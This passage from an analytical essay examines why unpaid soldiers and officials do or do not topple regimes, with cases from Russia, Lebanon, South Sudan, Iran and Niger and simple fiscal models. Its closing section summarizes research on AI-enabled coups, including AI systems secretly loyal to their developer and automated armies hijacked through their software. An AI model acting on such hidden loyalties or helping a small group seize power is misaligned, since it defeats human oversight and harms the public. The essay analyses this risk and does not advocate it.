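Other writers think Yeltsin protected himself by strengthening the interior ministry's troops as a counterweight to the army. Taylor replies that these troops also shrank, that many of their officers had served in the army and would have been reluctant to fight it, and that divided armies elsewhere stage coups at least as often as united ones. Another possible reason for the calm is that the armed forces shrank by almost two-thirds between 1992 and 1999. Much of the reduction was planned, but many discontented officers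 left as part of it, and the later polls reached only those who stayed.

### What Lebanese soldiers and officials earned after 2019

Lebanon kept paying its soldiers, but in pounds that bought less and less. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) put army personnel spending at $1.655 billion in 2019, $332 million in 2020 and about $208 million in 2021. Many junior officers' pay fell from $2,000 a month to $200. A sergeant's pay had dropped from $860 to $129 by March 2021, according to the military publisher Janes.

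The dollar value of soldiers' pay kept falling with the pound. In early 2023, when a dollar cost 81,000 pounds, one soldier's salary was worth $75, down from $1,300 three years earlier, according to Kataeb's *Lebanon’s Army Suffers with Currency Collapse, as Desertions Mount*. The Middle East Institute's *Why Washington should provide direct cash payments* gives a lower figure, $30, for enlisted men. That figure came from army leaders, who were seeking foreign help and had reason to quote the worst month.

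Civilian officials also earned their salaries in Lebanese pounds. Without a raise, an official who had earned the equivalent of $1,000 in 2019 would have received about $125 at 12,000 pounds to the dollar and less than $20 at 81,000. The government made extra payments that covered part of the loss.

### Why most Lebanese soldiers stayed

L'Orient Today's *Soldiers are increasingly deserting the Lebanese army* reported an estimate that thousands of soldiers had left, while military reports cited by the news site Naharnet called desertion very "limited". Both could be right, since the army has about 80,000 members, according to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, and 4,000 deserters would be 5% of it. By comparison, the Afghan army had been losing about a third of its members every year.

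The Carnegie Endowment also describes desertion as relatively low, but says more soldiers were neglecting their duties, taking second jobs or going absent without leave. Army rules forbid second jobs, but commanders tolerated them. Soldiers usually had three or four days off after seven days on duty, which left them time to work elsewhere. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Cash-strapped Lebanese Soldiers Moonlight as Mechanics, Waiters*, a 28-year-old soldier describes working three days a week at a garage with his uncle and says almost all his army friends had second jobs. Some brigades began farming the land around their bases.

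Soldiers also had benefits to lose. The army provides health care and help with education to an estimated 400,000 people in military families, according to The Badil's *Force For Funds*. Commanders emphasized health care more as wages lost their value, and Naharnet reported that some soldiers who had asked for a discharge changed their minds. These benefits gave soldiers a reason to stay, much as the wages they were owed did for Russian workers.

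The army still attracted recruits. In 2025 the cabinet approved 4,500 more soldiers for the south, and 1,341 of the first 1,500 had deployed there by 20 June. A 21-year-old cadet told L'Orient Today, in *If it were for the money, I wouldn't do this job*, that he served for love of the country. He was unlikely to give a different reason just after an army ceremony, but the pay was a poor reason to join.

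### American and Qatari money

Foreign governments made up part of the loss. In January 2023 the United States announced a $72 million programme that paid soldiers and police $100 a month for six months through the United Nations. This more than doubled the income of a soldier earning $75 a month. Washington values the army as a counterweight to Iranian-backed Hezbollah. Axios' *Lebanon crisis threatens stability of security forces* (2023) reported that second jobs and desertions were putting the country's security at risk.

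Qatar has given Lebanon's army tens of millions of dollars since 2019, according to *Qatar will help revive Lebanon's economy, from fixing its power grid* (Mroue, 2026). If all of it went to pay, every $10 million would give each soldier about $125.

Civil servants had no comparable sponsor and went on strike repeatedly. In the summer of 2022, a strike by finance ministry staff delayed salaries across the public sector.

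### The pay disputes of 2026

The Lebanese government has raised pay several times since then. A decree under Yassine Jaber, finance minister since 2025, gave serving soldiers an extra 14 million pounds a month (about $155) and retired soldiers 12 million, according to the broadcaster LBCI. In July 2026 parliament funded a further raise for soldiers and civil servants, backdated to 1 March, the newspaper Al-Anbaa reported.

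The raise took state pay from 13 to 19 times the basic salary, according to Saida Online's *معلومات للـLBCI* (2026). If basic salaries are the same as before the crisis and a dollar costs about 60 times as many pounds, the raise lifted state pay in dollars from just over a fifth of its 2019 level to roughly a third.

Backdating the raise also created new arrears. By the end of August the government owed each employee six months of the raise, or almost two months' pay at the new rate. It decided to pay this in instalments, and public employees went on strike on 10 August, according to Hezbollah's television channel, Al-Manar. Retired soldiers blocked roads in September because the draft 2027 budget contained no salary increase. They wanted a minimum wage of $1,200, according to Naharnet's *Retired servicemen block roads protesting 2027 state budget* (2026). Retired soldiers can protest without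 disobeying an order, so they may give serving soldiers a safe way to press their demands. In October Qatar promised to keep supporting the army.

### Conditions under which arrears may not topple a regime

Six conditions could have protected the two governments. A condition explains less, though, if it was also present where a regime fell.

| Condition | Russia | Lebanon | Present where a regime fell? |
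|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers have other income | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly from looting in Zaire |
| People cannot tell whom to blame | Yes for civilians, less so for officers | Partly | Unclear |
| Foreign governments provide money | Loans to the state | Cash for soldiers | Yes, in Afghanistan in 2021 |
| Officers reject military rule | Yes | Probably | Yes, in Albania, whose army had no tradition of coups |
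| Voters can change the government | Yes | Yes | Partly, in Albania, after a disputed election |
| No rival force is ready to take over | Yes, outside Chechnya | Mostly | Yes in Benin, no in Zaire, Afghanistan and Syria |

Other income does more to prevent collapse when soldiers earn it honestly. Mobutu's soldiers turned civilians against the army by robbing them. A Lebanese soldier who repairs cars for extra money doesn't provoke that hostility, and Janes described the army in 2021 as the only state institution that most Lebanese respected.

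Confusion over who was to blame explains less in Lebanon than in Russia. The protesters of 2019 blamed the whole political class but still came out in huge numbers. Soldiers could see that their commander, General Joseph Aoun, was on their side. In March 2021 he asked the country's politicians, "where are you and what are you doing?" Mutineers elsewhere often suspected their own generals, but soldiers who heard Aoun had less reason to.

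Foreign money was probably helpful but not essential. The International Monetary Fund lent Russia billions of dollars, and officers still went unpaid. In Lebanon, the American payments began more than three years into the crisis, after the army had held together through the steepest fall in pay.

Lebanese officers' beliefs are harder to judge because there seem to be no polls of them like those Taylor used for Russia. Fear of splitting the army may restrain them as much as principle. The army split along religious lines during the civil war of 1975–1990, and it still recruits from every community, so a coup could divide it again.

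Elections gave ambitious generals a legal route to power. Alexander Lebed, a retired Russian general, came third in the 1996 presidential election and later became a regional governor. Lebanon's parliament elected Aoun president in January 2025. Elections did less to get wages paid. Yeltsin promised to clear the arrears during his 1996 campaign and won, but a larger share of employees had overdue wages that autumn than a year earlier.

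The lack of a rival force best distinguishes Russia and Lebanon from Zaire, Afghanistan and Syria. Chechen fighters could defeat Russian troops in Chechnya but had no prospect of governing Russia, and no other government was offering to hire the army's officers, as Ukraine had in 1991. Hezbollah had its own paid fighters, but it recruited mainly Shia Muslims and already had ministers and members of parliament, so it had little to gain from overthrowing the state. Soldiers in both countries could stay at their posts without expecting punishment from a victorious enemy. Benin is the main exception to this pattern, because Kérékou lost power to unarmed strikers without facing a rival army.

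### How both states lost capacity

Both governments survived, but with weaker forces. Many Russian units spent their time struggling to feed themselves instead of training, and the army lost the first Chechen war of 1994–1996 to a much smaller opponent. Missed pay was only one reason for the defeat. Many senior officers had also opposed the war because they thought the army should not fight inside Russia.

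Lebanon's army could not stop Hezbollah from firing rockets at Israel in March 2026, or Israel from capturing dozens of towns and villages in the war that followed. Better pay would not have made the army strong enough to stop Israel, and even a well-paid army might have avoided fighting Hezbollah for fear of another civil war. The effect of low pay is easier to see in everyday work, with soldiers absent from their units and ministries closed by strikes.

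A government can stay in office with far fewer reliable troops than it needs to control the whole country. Yeltsin needed only a small force to storm the parliament in 1993, but tens of thousands of soldiers could not hold Chechnya.

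## Whom rulers pay first, and how revenue then falls further

Fiscal triage means deciding whom to pay first when money is short. A ruler who needs only a small loyal force to stay in office can pay that force and let everyone else wait. Rulers usually pay the presidential guard first, then the army, the police, and finally teachers, nurses and clerks, because armed men can remove a ruler fastest. A guard with a grievance can seize the palace overnight, whereas Benin's teachers needed more than a year of strikes.

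Mobutu treated his presidential division better than the rest of his army, and Benin's government paid much of its military before it paid its strikers. Russia was an exception. In 1996 its officers were owed more months of pay than its teachers. Most Russian officers rejected military rule, so Yeltsin may have thought he could safely delay their pay.

### South Sudan's order of payment

South Sudan's public service minister announced on 24 August 2026 that the army had begun receiving salaries that day and that other "organized forces", such as the police, would be paid next, followed by public servants (Atem 2026, *Government begins salary payments for public sector workers*). Two months later, some civil servants were still queueing at banks for their pay (Lasuba 2026, *Civil servants still await salaries despite government payment directive*).

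Soldiers had priority for pay but still went unpaid. A United Nations panel of experts (2025) found that many members of the security forces, like many civil servants, had gone without pay for more than a year. The government still owed both groups arrears in July 2026, according to *Public urge government to pay at least six months of salary arrears* (Mapal, 2026).

Part of the problem is the size of the security forces. South Sudan's 2015 budget covered 465,041 government personnel, more than 85% of them in security work, according to research by the political sociologist Emmanuelle Veuillet in allAfrica's *South Sudan* (2026). Not paying any of the civilians, who numbered fewer than 70,000, would have saved too little to make up for a large loss of revenue.

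The figures below, in billions of South Sudanese pounds, show which agencies got the money from July 2024 to June 2025. They come from the *FY 2024/25 Annual Budget Performance Report* (2026) of South Sudan's Ministry of Finance and Planning.

| Agency | Approved | Spent | Spent per 100 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Presidential Affairs | 23 | 1,373 | 5,873 |
| National Security Service | 59 | 683 | 1,162 |
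| Defence | 288 | 428 | 149 |
| Police | 159 | 160 | 101 |
| Education | 224 | 169 | 75 |
| Revenue authority | 43 | 21 | 48 |
| Health | 52 | 22 | 42 |

These figures are unaudited, and inflation probably pushed up spending in pounds. But inflation affected every agency, so it cannot explain why the secret service spent almost twelve times its budget while the health sector spent less than half.

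The ranking fits fiscal triage well, but little of the extra money went to recorded wages. Wages made up only 7.5 billion of the 683 billion pounds the National Security Service spent. Almost all the rest was recorded as "goods and services", a category that could cover weapons, unrecorded cash payments to agents, or theft. A UN inquiry, summarized in allAfrica's *South Sudan* (2025), found that officials had siphoned off public revenue through off-budget schemes and politically connected contracts.

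The presidential ministry spent 1,362 billion pounds on goods and services, more than twice the recorded wages of the entire government. The arrears were therefore partly a choice, and the finance ministry concedes in its report that the government could have cleared some of them "if proper prioritization was done".

Unpaid civil servants mostly stayed in their jobs. *Three months without pay would bring fire in neighbouring countries* (Chang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a presidential adviser praised them for coming to work after months and even years without salaries. Veuillet, who spent 22 months in the country and followed six civil servants closely, gives more practical reasons for staying. Other work was scarce, and a post still brought status, useful contacts, paid places at charities' training workshops and some hope of a future salary. By April 2017 a director's monthly salary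 bought only 20 kilograms of rice and 10 of beans, so officials also farmed or traded.

Six people from one region cannot represent a whole civil service, but their reasons resemble those of unpaid Russian workers and help explain why a ruler may think it safe to pay civilians last. However, the activist Edmund Yakani says in Radio Tamazuj's *A budget on paper, hardship on the ground* that late salaries lead to poor performance and services that people never receive.

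### Security pay in Iran

Iran's budgets also favour its armed forces, though they show less about wages. Military allocations nearly tripled in the year that began in March 2025, according to Iran Daily's *PBO confirms planned hike in next year's military funding*. The bill for the following year proposed raising them by a further 145% or so, the Iranian news agency WANA reported. The economist Kamran Nadri, cited by Iran International, said the government was trying to close its deficit by holding down public employees' wages.

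The 145% increase for the military is much smaller after inflation. *Guns or groceries?* (Vujanovic, 2026) reports that urban households faced prices 84.4% higher in August 2026 than a year earlier. If prices rose by that much between the two budget years, the increase would be about 33% in real terms. Some of the money would go on weapons, and a government at war may not collect enough revenue to spend what it planned.

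In April 2026, after ceasefire talks with the United States failed, an insider predicted to Reuters that Iran would have trouble making payroll without new funds, according to Fortune (2026). The claim that security forces were already being paid late comes mainly from one opposition outlet, Iran International, which cites unnamed sources. Its *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026) reported in March that police Special Units had been notified of delayed salaries for the third time that year.

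Militarnyi's *Desertions, Supply Shortages, and Fractures Between the Army and IRGC* cites Iran International's own sources, so it does not independently confirm the wider reports of desertion. According to an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, the security forces stayed broadly loyal during the January 2026 uprising, and an Israeli newspaper has little reason to exaggerate their loyalty. The article also mentions that the intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, reportedly published and then removed a warning against desertion. Some Guards may have left over low wages, but there is no solid evidence that many did.

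### How unpaid staff reduce revenue

The civilians who are paid last include the people who collect the government's taxes. An unpaid customs officer may stay home or take a bribe to let a lorry through. Suppose the duty on a load is $1,000 and the officer accepts $200 to ignore it. The treasury loses $1,000, five times what it would have spent to pay the officer the same amount in wages.

South Sudan's non-oil revenue reached 2.6 trillion pounds in 2024/25, more than double the forecast, even though its revenue authority spent less than half its approved budget. Inflation probably explains much of the excess over the forecast, but the IMF (2025) also called this revenue strong and said it had allowed the government to resume salary payments.

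One possible reason is that the authority can keep a tenth of the non-oil revenue it collects. The budget set aside 55 billion pounds for this, more than the authority's ordinary budget. By August 2026 the authority had also hired private companies to help with collection. A government can apparently protect its revenue by continuing to pay its tax collectors, even while it neglects other civilians.

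### A worked example

Suppose a government's revenue falls from 100 to 60. It pays its coercive forces first, at a cost of 35, and owes its civilian staff 50. Unpaid staff collect less, so revenue in the next period is

revenue × (1 − 0.4 × unpaid share of civilian pay).

In the first period the civilians receive the remaining 25, half of what the government owes them. Revenue therefore falls by 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

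| Period | Revenue | Paid to forces | Paid to civilians | Unpaid share of civilian pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 48 | 35 | 13 | 74% |
| 3 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 0 | 100% |

By the third period the government cannot pay even its forces in full, although it has paid them first throughout. If it had paid everyone the same share from the start, revenue would have fallen by only 12% after the first period. But the forces would have received less than 25 of their 35 immediately, a risk that few rulers would want to take.

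This result depends on the assumption that losses accumulate. Each fall starts from the revenue left after the previous one, as if traders who learned to smuggle never stopped. If revenue instead depended only on how well the government paid its staff in the last period, and would return to 60 if it paid them in full, revenue would settle at about 37 and the forces would always get their 35. The size of the effect matters less. If losses accumulate but the 0.4 is reduced to 0.2, revenue still drops below 35, in the fifth period instead of the third.

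The government could stop the spiral by paying tax and customs officers straight after the soldiers. If these officers cost 5 of the 50 owed to civilians and only their work affects revenue, revenue would stay at 60 and the other civilians would get 20 of the 45 owed to them. Foreign aid of 25 a period would also stop the spiral for as long as it lasted.

Oil revenue would delay the shortfall because collecting it takes few officials. If oil provided 30 of the 60 and only the other 30 shrank, the forces would first go short in the seventh period.

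### Printing money and the Tanzi effect

A government with its own currency can also try to print the missing 25. According to the IMF, South Sudan resumed creating money to cover its deficit in December 2023, while salary arrears were building up. The new money helps pay wages at first, but it also raises prices, which reduces the real value of tax revenue.

Inflation reduces real tax revenue when prices rise between the moment a tax is due and the moment it is paid, which is known as the Tanzi effect. In *Zaïre's Hyperinflation, 1990-96*, Beaugrand (1997) built a model in which inflation lowers government revenue and revenue affects how much currency people want to hold. The second link may exist because people need currency to pay taxes, so they have less reason to hold it when the government collects little. They then spend it sooner, which raises prices again and makes the next tax payment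 worth even less.

Zaire's inflation shows how large the Tanzi effect can be. The yearly rates below come from IMF statistics reproduced by Watkins. The last column assumes that prices rose steadily through the year and that taxpayers paid two months late.

| Year | Inflation | Equivalent monthly rate | Real value lost by a tax paid two months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 82% | 5% | 10% |
| 1991 | 2,254% | 30% | 41% |
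| 1992 | 4,130% | 37% | 46% |
| 1993 | 1,987% | 29% | 40% |
| 1994 | 23,773% | 58% | 60% |
| 1995 | 542% | 17% | 27% |
| 1996 | 659% | 18% | 29% |

In 1994 inflation would have cut the real value of a tax payment by 60% during a two-month delay, even if every official was honest. It also gave taxpayers a strong reason to pay late. Zaire could not print unlimited banknotes, because a company outside the government's control produced them and wanted payment in hard currency. Watkins writes that the government eventually could not find the money to pay the company.

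### When people abandon the currency

CORE Econ's *The sky's the limit* explains that people hold less of a currency when inflation rises, so the government has to create money faster to raise the same seigniorage. In Zaire, the rich could exchange spare cash for dollars, while poorer people had to keep enough local currency to buy food and bore more of the loss.

A standard formula, from the economist Phillip Cagan, puts the real revenue from creating money at

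*π* × *m* × e^(−*aπ*),

where *π* is the rate of inflation, *m* is the real value of the currency people would hold if prices were stable, and *a* measures how strongly inflation drives them away from it. The government raises the most when *π* equals 1/*a*. Printing faster than that brings in less.

Suppose *m* is 20 and *a* is 1. The most the government can raise is about 7.4 a year, at an inflation rate of 100%, which is less than a third of the 25 missing in the worked example. If *a* rises to 3, the maximum drops to 2.5, at an inflation rate of 33%. Something like this happened in Burundi, where civil war in the 1990s cut both aid and domestic revenue and the government turned to printing money. Nkurunziza (2004), in *How Long Can Inflation Tax Compensate for the Loss of Government Revenue*, found that the sensitivity to inflation, which *a* measures, trebled between the pre-war and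 war periods, so printing became less effective as the government needed it more.

Inflation can also slow the spiral by reducing the real value of government spending. Cardoso (1998), in *Virtual Deficits and the Patinkin Effect*, argues that this is how some countries lived with four-digit inflation without open hyperinflation. In the worked example, the government collects 60 and owes 85. If prices double before it collects or pays any of this money, the real gap falls from 25 to 12.5. But the soldiers' 35 is then worth only 17.5, so inflation has narrowed the gap by cutting the real pay of the people the ruler most wanted to protect, even though they were paid first.

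Miller and Ndhlela (2019), in *Money Demand and Seignorage Maximization before the End of the Zimbabwean Dollar*, note that Zimbabwe's hyperinflation was unusual because the currency ended before the regime did. The country switched to foreign money, so the government could no longer print its soldiers' wages. But it also stopped eroding its own tax revenue through inflation, because taxes paid in US dollars don't lose their value before the treasury receives them.

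### Looting and army businesses

Rulers who cannot pay their forces can let them raise their own money. The UN experts found that unpaid South Sudanese soldiers and officials were running checkpoints, making charcoal and helping with illegal gold mining and logging. The treasury spends nothing on this, but it can lose revenue, because a trader who has paid at several checkpoints has less left for customs duties and may stop trading altogether. Letting soldiers loot can therefore speed up the fall in revenue even though it keeps them in their posts, as it did in Zaire.

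An army that owns businesses or sells the country's oil has a steadier income and does not need to rob people at roadblocks, but the ruler gives up some control. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, argues that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to rely on revenue from the state, whereas the state now relies on revenue that the Guards in effect collect. Tax increases and welfare cuts have not made up for the oil income that the state itself has lost.

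This arrangement probably protects the Guards from the late wages reported among the police. It also prevents civilian leaders from disciplining the Guards by withholding money, and could let the Guards withhold money from those leaders. A force with its own income has less to lose by disobeying, unless it needs the ruler's permission to keep its businesses.

### Foreign troops and the mutiny in Niger

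Foreign troops can protect a ruler whose own soldiers will not. Late on 28 August 2026, soldiers took comrades hostage at the main airbase in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and shooting broke out near the presidential palace. The soldiers were challenging General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had ruled since a coup in 2023. State media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026).

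The soldiers held out at the base for hours. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) said they resisted until Russia's Africa Corps, a Kremlin-controlled paramilitary force, intervened on the ground and from the air. The Corps was believed to have only 200–300 people in the country, but its help may have been decisive because the rebels outnumbered the presidential guards sent to retake the base. Forces loyal to Tchiani killed or arrested dozens of soldiers, and senior officers later thanked the Russians, according to Associated Press' *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026).

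The account of the officers' thanks comes from Russia's ambassador, who had an interest in promoting the Africa Corps. But independent analysts and diplomats also described the corps' intervention. Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026) quoted the ambassador as saying that the corps had received a request for help. The corps also had its own reason to fight, because its headquarters in Niger were at the same airport.

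Pay does not seem to have caused the revolt. Many of the soldiers had been fighting jihadist groups, and analysts attributed their anger to worsening attacks. One attack about a week earlier had reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers in the southern region of Dosso. The government gave no cause, and the soldiers' aims are unclear, since gunfire near the palace would also fit an attempted coup. A government that paid every soldier on time could still face such a revolt if it kept sending them to posts where they were likely to die.

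Foreign forces can also make a ruler's own troops less reliable. The NESA Center's *Institutional Attrition and Coercive Resilience* (2026) describes Iran's decision to use foreign Shia militias against Iranian civilians as a possible threat to the loyalty of the Basij, the Guards' domestic militia. Escribà-Folch and colleagues found more mutinies in years when governments began recruiting foreigners. Their finding concerns recruits to a national army, however, while the Shia militias and the Africa Corps are allied forces.

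Foreign troops do not expect a pension from the ruler or sympathize with a crowd of his citizens, but their own government can call them home. They are also easier to use in a capital than across a whole country. A few hundred Russians could help retake an airbase in Niamey but could not guard the scattered posts where Niger's soldiers were being killed, so the grievance behind the mutiny remained.

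## Whether automated enforcement would remove the check

No government has yet replaced most of its soldiers or officials with machines, so the evidence here is limited to arguments about what could happen and a few early signs. If machines did the work of paid soldiers and officials, a ruler might run out of money without losing the means to enforce orders.

### The case that rulers could stop needing people

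Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They write that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants to run the government and a large workforce to produce income, and that any of these groups can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of this work while obeying only one person. Strikes would then achieve little, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

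The report is mainly about how a small group might seize power. It considers machines that openly obey a leader, AI systems that are secretly loyal to their developer, and cases in which a few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. The first is most relevant to unpaid soldiers, because it would let a ruler do without them.

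Davidson and co-authors assume AI that outperforms the best human experts and can control robots capable of fully replacing soldiers, but a ruler would not have to automate the whole army. The paper notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. By the same reasoning, a modest number of armed machines might hold a capital while unpaid troops elsewhere went home.

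### How far machines do the work in late 2026

Of the tasks of enforcement, surveillance has been automated the most. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes AI-enabled cameras that African governments have clustered where opposition parties organize, rather than where ordinary crime is highest. The cameras can deter organizing because people know the state could identify them. The Insider reports that facial recognition software from the Russian company NtechLab has also appeared in Iran.

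Software also makes some decisions about individuals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a Chinese citizen's phone showed a green, yellow or red health code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or leave home. In 2022 depositors in Henan province planned to protest after losing access to their savings, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) uses the case to show how such a system can provoke anger. The case also shows how a few officials could stop many people from travelling without sending police after each one.

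People usually still have to approve the more serious decisions, but their approval may be a formality. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six government surveillance and policing systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and found that users often failed to follow the procedures meant to keep a human in control. An official who approves whatever the software recommends is unlikely to refuse an unjust order but still expects to be paid.

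Clerical work is harder to assess. AI can draft letters, summarize files and check applications. Eight technology companies have agreed to supply software for the US Defense Department's classified networks, according to The Decoder, but these agreements don't show how many officials the software has replaced. Davidson and co-authors expect cheap AI labour to let governments use legal powers they now lack the staff to use. A ruler could then investigate far more opponents without hiring anyone, even if no existing official lost a job.

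Rulers still need more people for using force than for any other task. Ukraine probably has more experience with ground robots than any other country, and Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold its front line. Bidochko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that its robots carried out more than 100,000 missions between the start of 2026 and 20 August. In one brigade, however, about 95% of robot tasks involved carrying supplies or evacuating casualties, and only 2% involved combat.

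Even armed robots usually need people nearby. *War’s next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robotic machine gun that a soldier controls with a tablet, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. In November 2026 a different robot drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, but soldiers had scanned the route beforehand and the crew watched for mines and drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes an operation in which robots broke into enemy lines to clear the way for infantry.

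Ukraine has also tried attacking without infantry. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones stopped the robots. That failure is weak evidence of how such machines would do against civilians, who have no drones to destroy them. But police work includes searching houses and arresting people alive, which an armed robot built for the front is poorly equipped to do.

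### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best statistical evidence concerns an earlier technology, facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined almost three million Chinese government contracts with reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They found that police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

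Beraja and colleagues measured how strongly each area reacted to weather that tends to encourage protest, because police bought AI where they expected trouble and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The weather had about a quarter less effect in areas where security agencies had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition AI. When the agencies had also bought more cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies made no clear difference, which suggests the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments. However, the estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise and only borderline significant in the basic analysis.

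A year after buying the AI technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is the closest evidence so far that AI reduces a ruler's need for paid enforcers. But fewer new hires do not necessarily mean a smaller police force, and someone still had to act on what the desk officers found. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

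Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as digital surveillance has spread. Unpaid wages are among the grievances behind it. Surveillance could still prevent some protests while other causes produce more of them. Carrozza and colleagues also stress that China's system relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, all of which existed before AI.

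They think AI may help would-be autocrats more than established ones. A government that never had a network of informers like China's can now buy much of a surveillance system ready-made. Because it never paid informers, it would have no such wages to cut, so its payroll could stay the same even as its control grew.

### What a machine costs

In The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Ukrainian says of the robots, "They don't need food, they don't need water". Robots also have no families to support and will not mutiny over unpaid wages. But they need electricity, spare parts, software updates and people who can repair them, as Afghanistan's air force did.

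Machines also wear out or break, especially in combat. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Enemy action and other hazards destroyed six robots sent to bring him out before a seventh succeeded. An army that loses robots at anything like that rate has to keep buying new ones, so it must pay its suppliers regularly, much as it must pay soldiers.

Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A robot standing guard around the clock for a year would cost about $158,000 at $18 an hour and $8,760 at $1. Three Afghan soldiers sharing the same post in 2019 would have cost $8,784 in wages for the year, at about $244 a month each. Three Syrian conscripts earning $40 a month each in 2024 would have cost $1,440.

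Soldiers also need food, housing and weapons, so wages understate their cost. Drones and fixed cameras can be much cheaper than humanoid robots. Even so, the governments most likely to miss a payroll tend to have the cheapest soldiers, and so the least to save by replacing them. Their rulers might still want machines because machines are more obedient than soldiers, but they would first need a lot of money to buy them.

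### The effect on a fiscal crisis

In the earlier example of fiscal triage, revenue fell to 60 while the coercive forces cost 35 and civilian staff cost 50. By the third period, the government could not fully pay even its soldiers. If machines cut the cost of enforcement from 35 to 10, revenue of 60 would exactly cover enforcement and civilian staff, and the spiral would never begin.

A larger fall in revenue would still start one. Suppose revenue drops to 40, and unpaid civilian wages reduce it further at the same rate as before.

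| Period | Revenue if enforcement costs 35 | Revenue if enforcement costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 33.6 |
| 3 | Enforcement already underfunded | 26.5 |
| 4 | Enforcement already underfunded | 19.4 |
| 5 | Enforcement already underfunded | 13.1 |
| 6 | Enforcement already underfunded | 8.2 |

The ruler with human forces cannot pay them in full after the first period. The ruler with machines can cover their cost until the sixth, which leaves more time for export prices to recover or a foreign patron to help. If software also collected the taxes, at a cost of 5, the ruler could leave every other civilian unpaid and keep going indefinitely on revenue of 15.

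These figures assume the machines always cost 10. A country that imports them has to pay in foreign currency, which often becomes more expensive in a fiscal crisis. Suppose imported parts and software make up 6 of the 10. If the local currency loses 90% of its value before domestic prices and tax receipts catch up, those imports cost 60, and the total bill rises to 64. Inflation would have lowered the treasury's costs by cutting human soldiers' real pay, but a foreign supplier has no reason to accept the same loss.

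Automation would also change what happens after a missed payment. Unpaid soldiers may be armed and a short drive from the palace. An unpaid supplier can stop deliveries, but the existing machines may run for weeks or months, giving the ruler time to look for money or another seller. Automation could therefore make a fiscal crisis less likely to cause a sudden revolt and more likely to cause a gradual loss of enforcement capacity.

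### Revenue without taxpayers

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers would still need income. Forethought suggests that AI could produce something like the "resource curse", the tendency of governments with oil or mineral revenue to become less accountable to their citizens. If most economic output came from AI systems, a government could tax the companies that ran them and have less reason to keep ordinary people prosperous. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an online forum, similarly argues that control of automated infrastructure could come to matter more than taxes on a broad workforce.

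This would apply mainly to countries that host the AI companies or their data centres. A country that bought AI services from abroad might lose income tax as software replaced its workers, while another government collected revenue from the profits. Automation could therefore cause a fiscal crisis in that country, even though it was supposed to help the ruler survive one.

A ruler with income from AI would still face some threats. In the formal models, oil revenue makes a coup more rewarding, and revenue from a few data centres would do the same. Whoever ran an automated economy might also gain the kind of independence that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have from civilian leaders.

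Commenters on the forum essay disagree about whether a ruler could hold territory without popular consent. One argues that no practical number of robots could protect a mine or factory from a truly hostile population unless the ruler were willing to kill them or drive them out. Others reply that a ruler who needed only the minerals might be willing to do that. Past rulers usually had an economic reason to keep their subjects alive and working, and an automated economy would weaken that reason.

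### Dependence on fewer people

A ruler with an automated army would still depend on the people who program, repair and supply it. But there would be far fewer of them than there were soldiers, so keeping them satisfied could cost less. Suppose 1,000 technicians earning $100,000 a year replace 100,000 soldiers earning $3,000. The payroll falls from $300 million to $100 million, and the ruler could double the technicians' pay and still save money.

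Each technician would also be much harder to replace, and a small group can organize more easily than an army scattered across a country. If they all stopped work, the ruler could lose the whole enforcement system at once. Fortune (2026) describes research on a similar problem in ordinary dictatorships, where leaders facing strong elites must keep insiders content or risk a coup. Mexican presidents, for instance, used repression to compensate their party's elite for reforms that threatened its influence. Technicians might also want political concessions, not just money.

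Davidson and co-authors would reply that AI could eventually replace the technicians too. But their report also describes how a developer could make the machines secretly loyal to someone else, or an outsider could hack them. A general who wanted to overthrow Mobutu had to persuade other soldiers to join, while someone who gained control of an automated army's software might not have to persuade anyone. Automation could thus protect a ruler from mass defection but increase the danger from one well-placed traitor.

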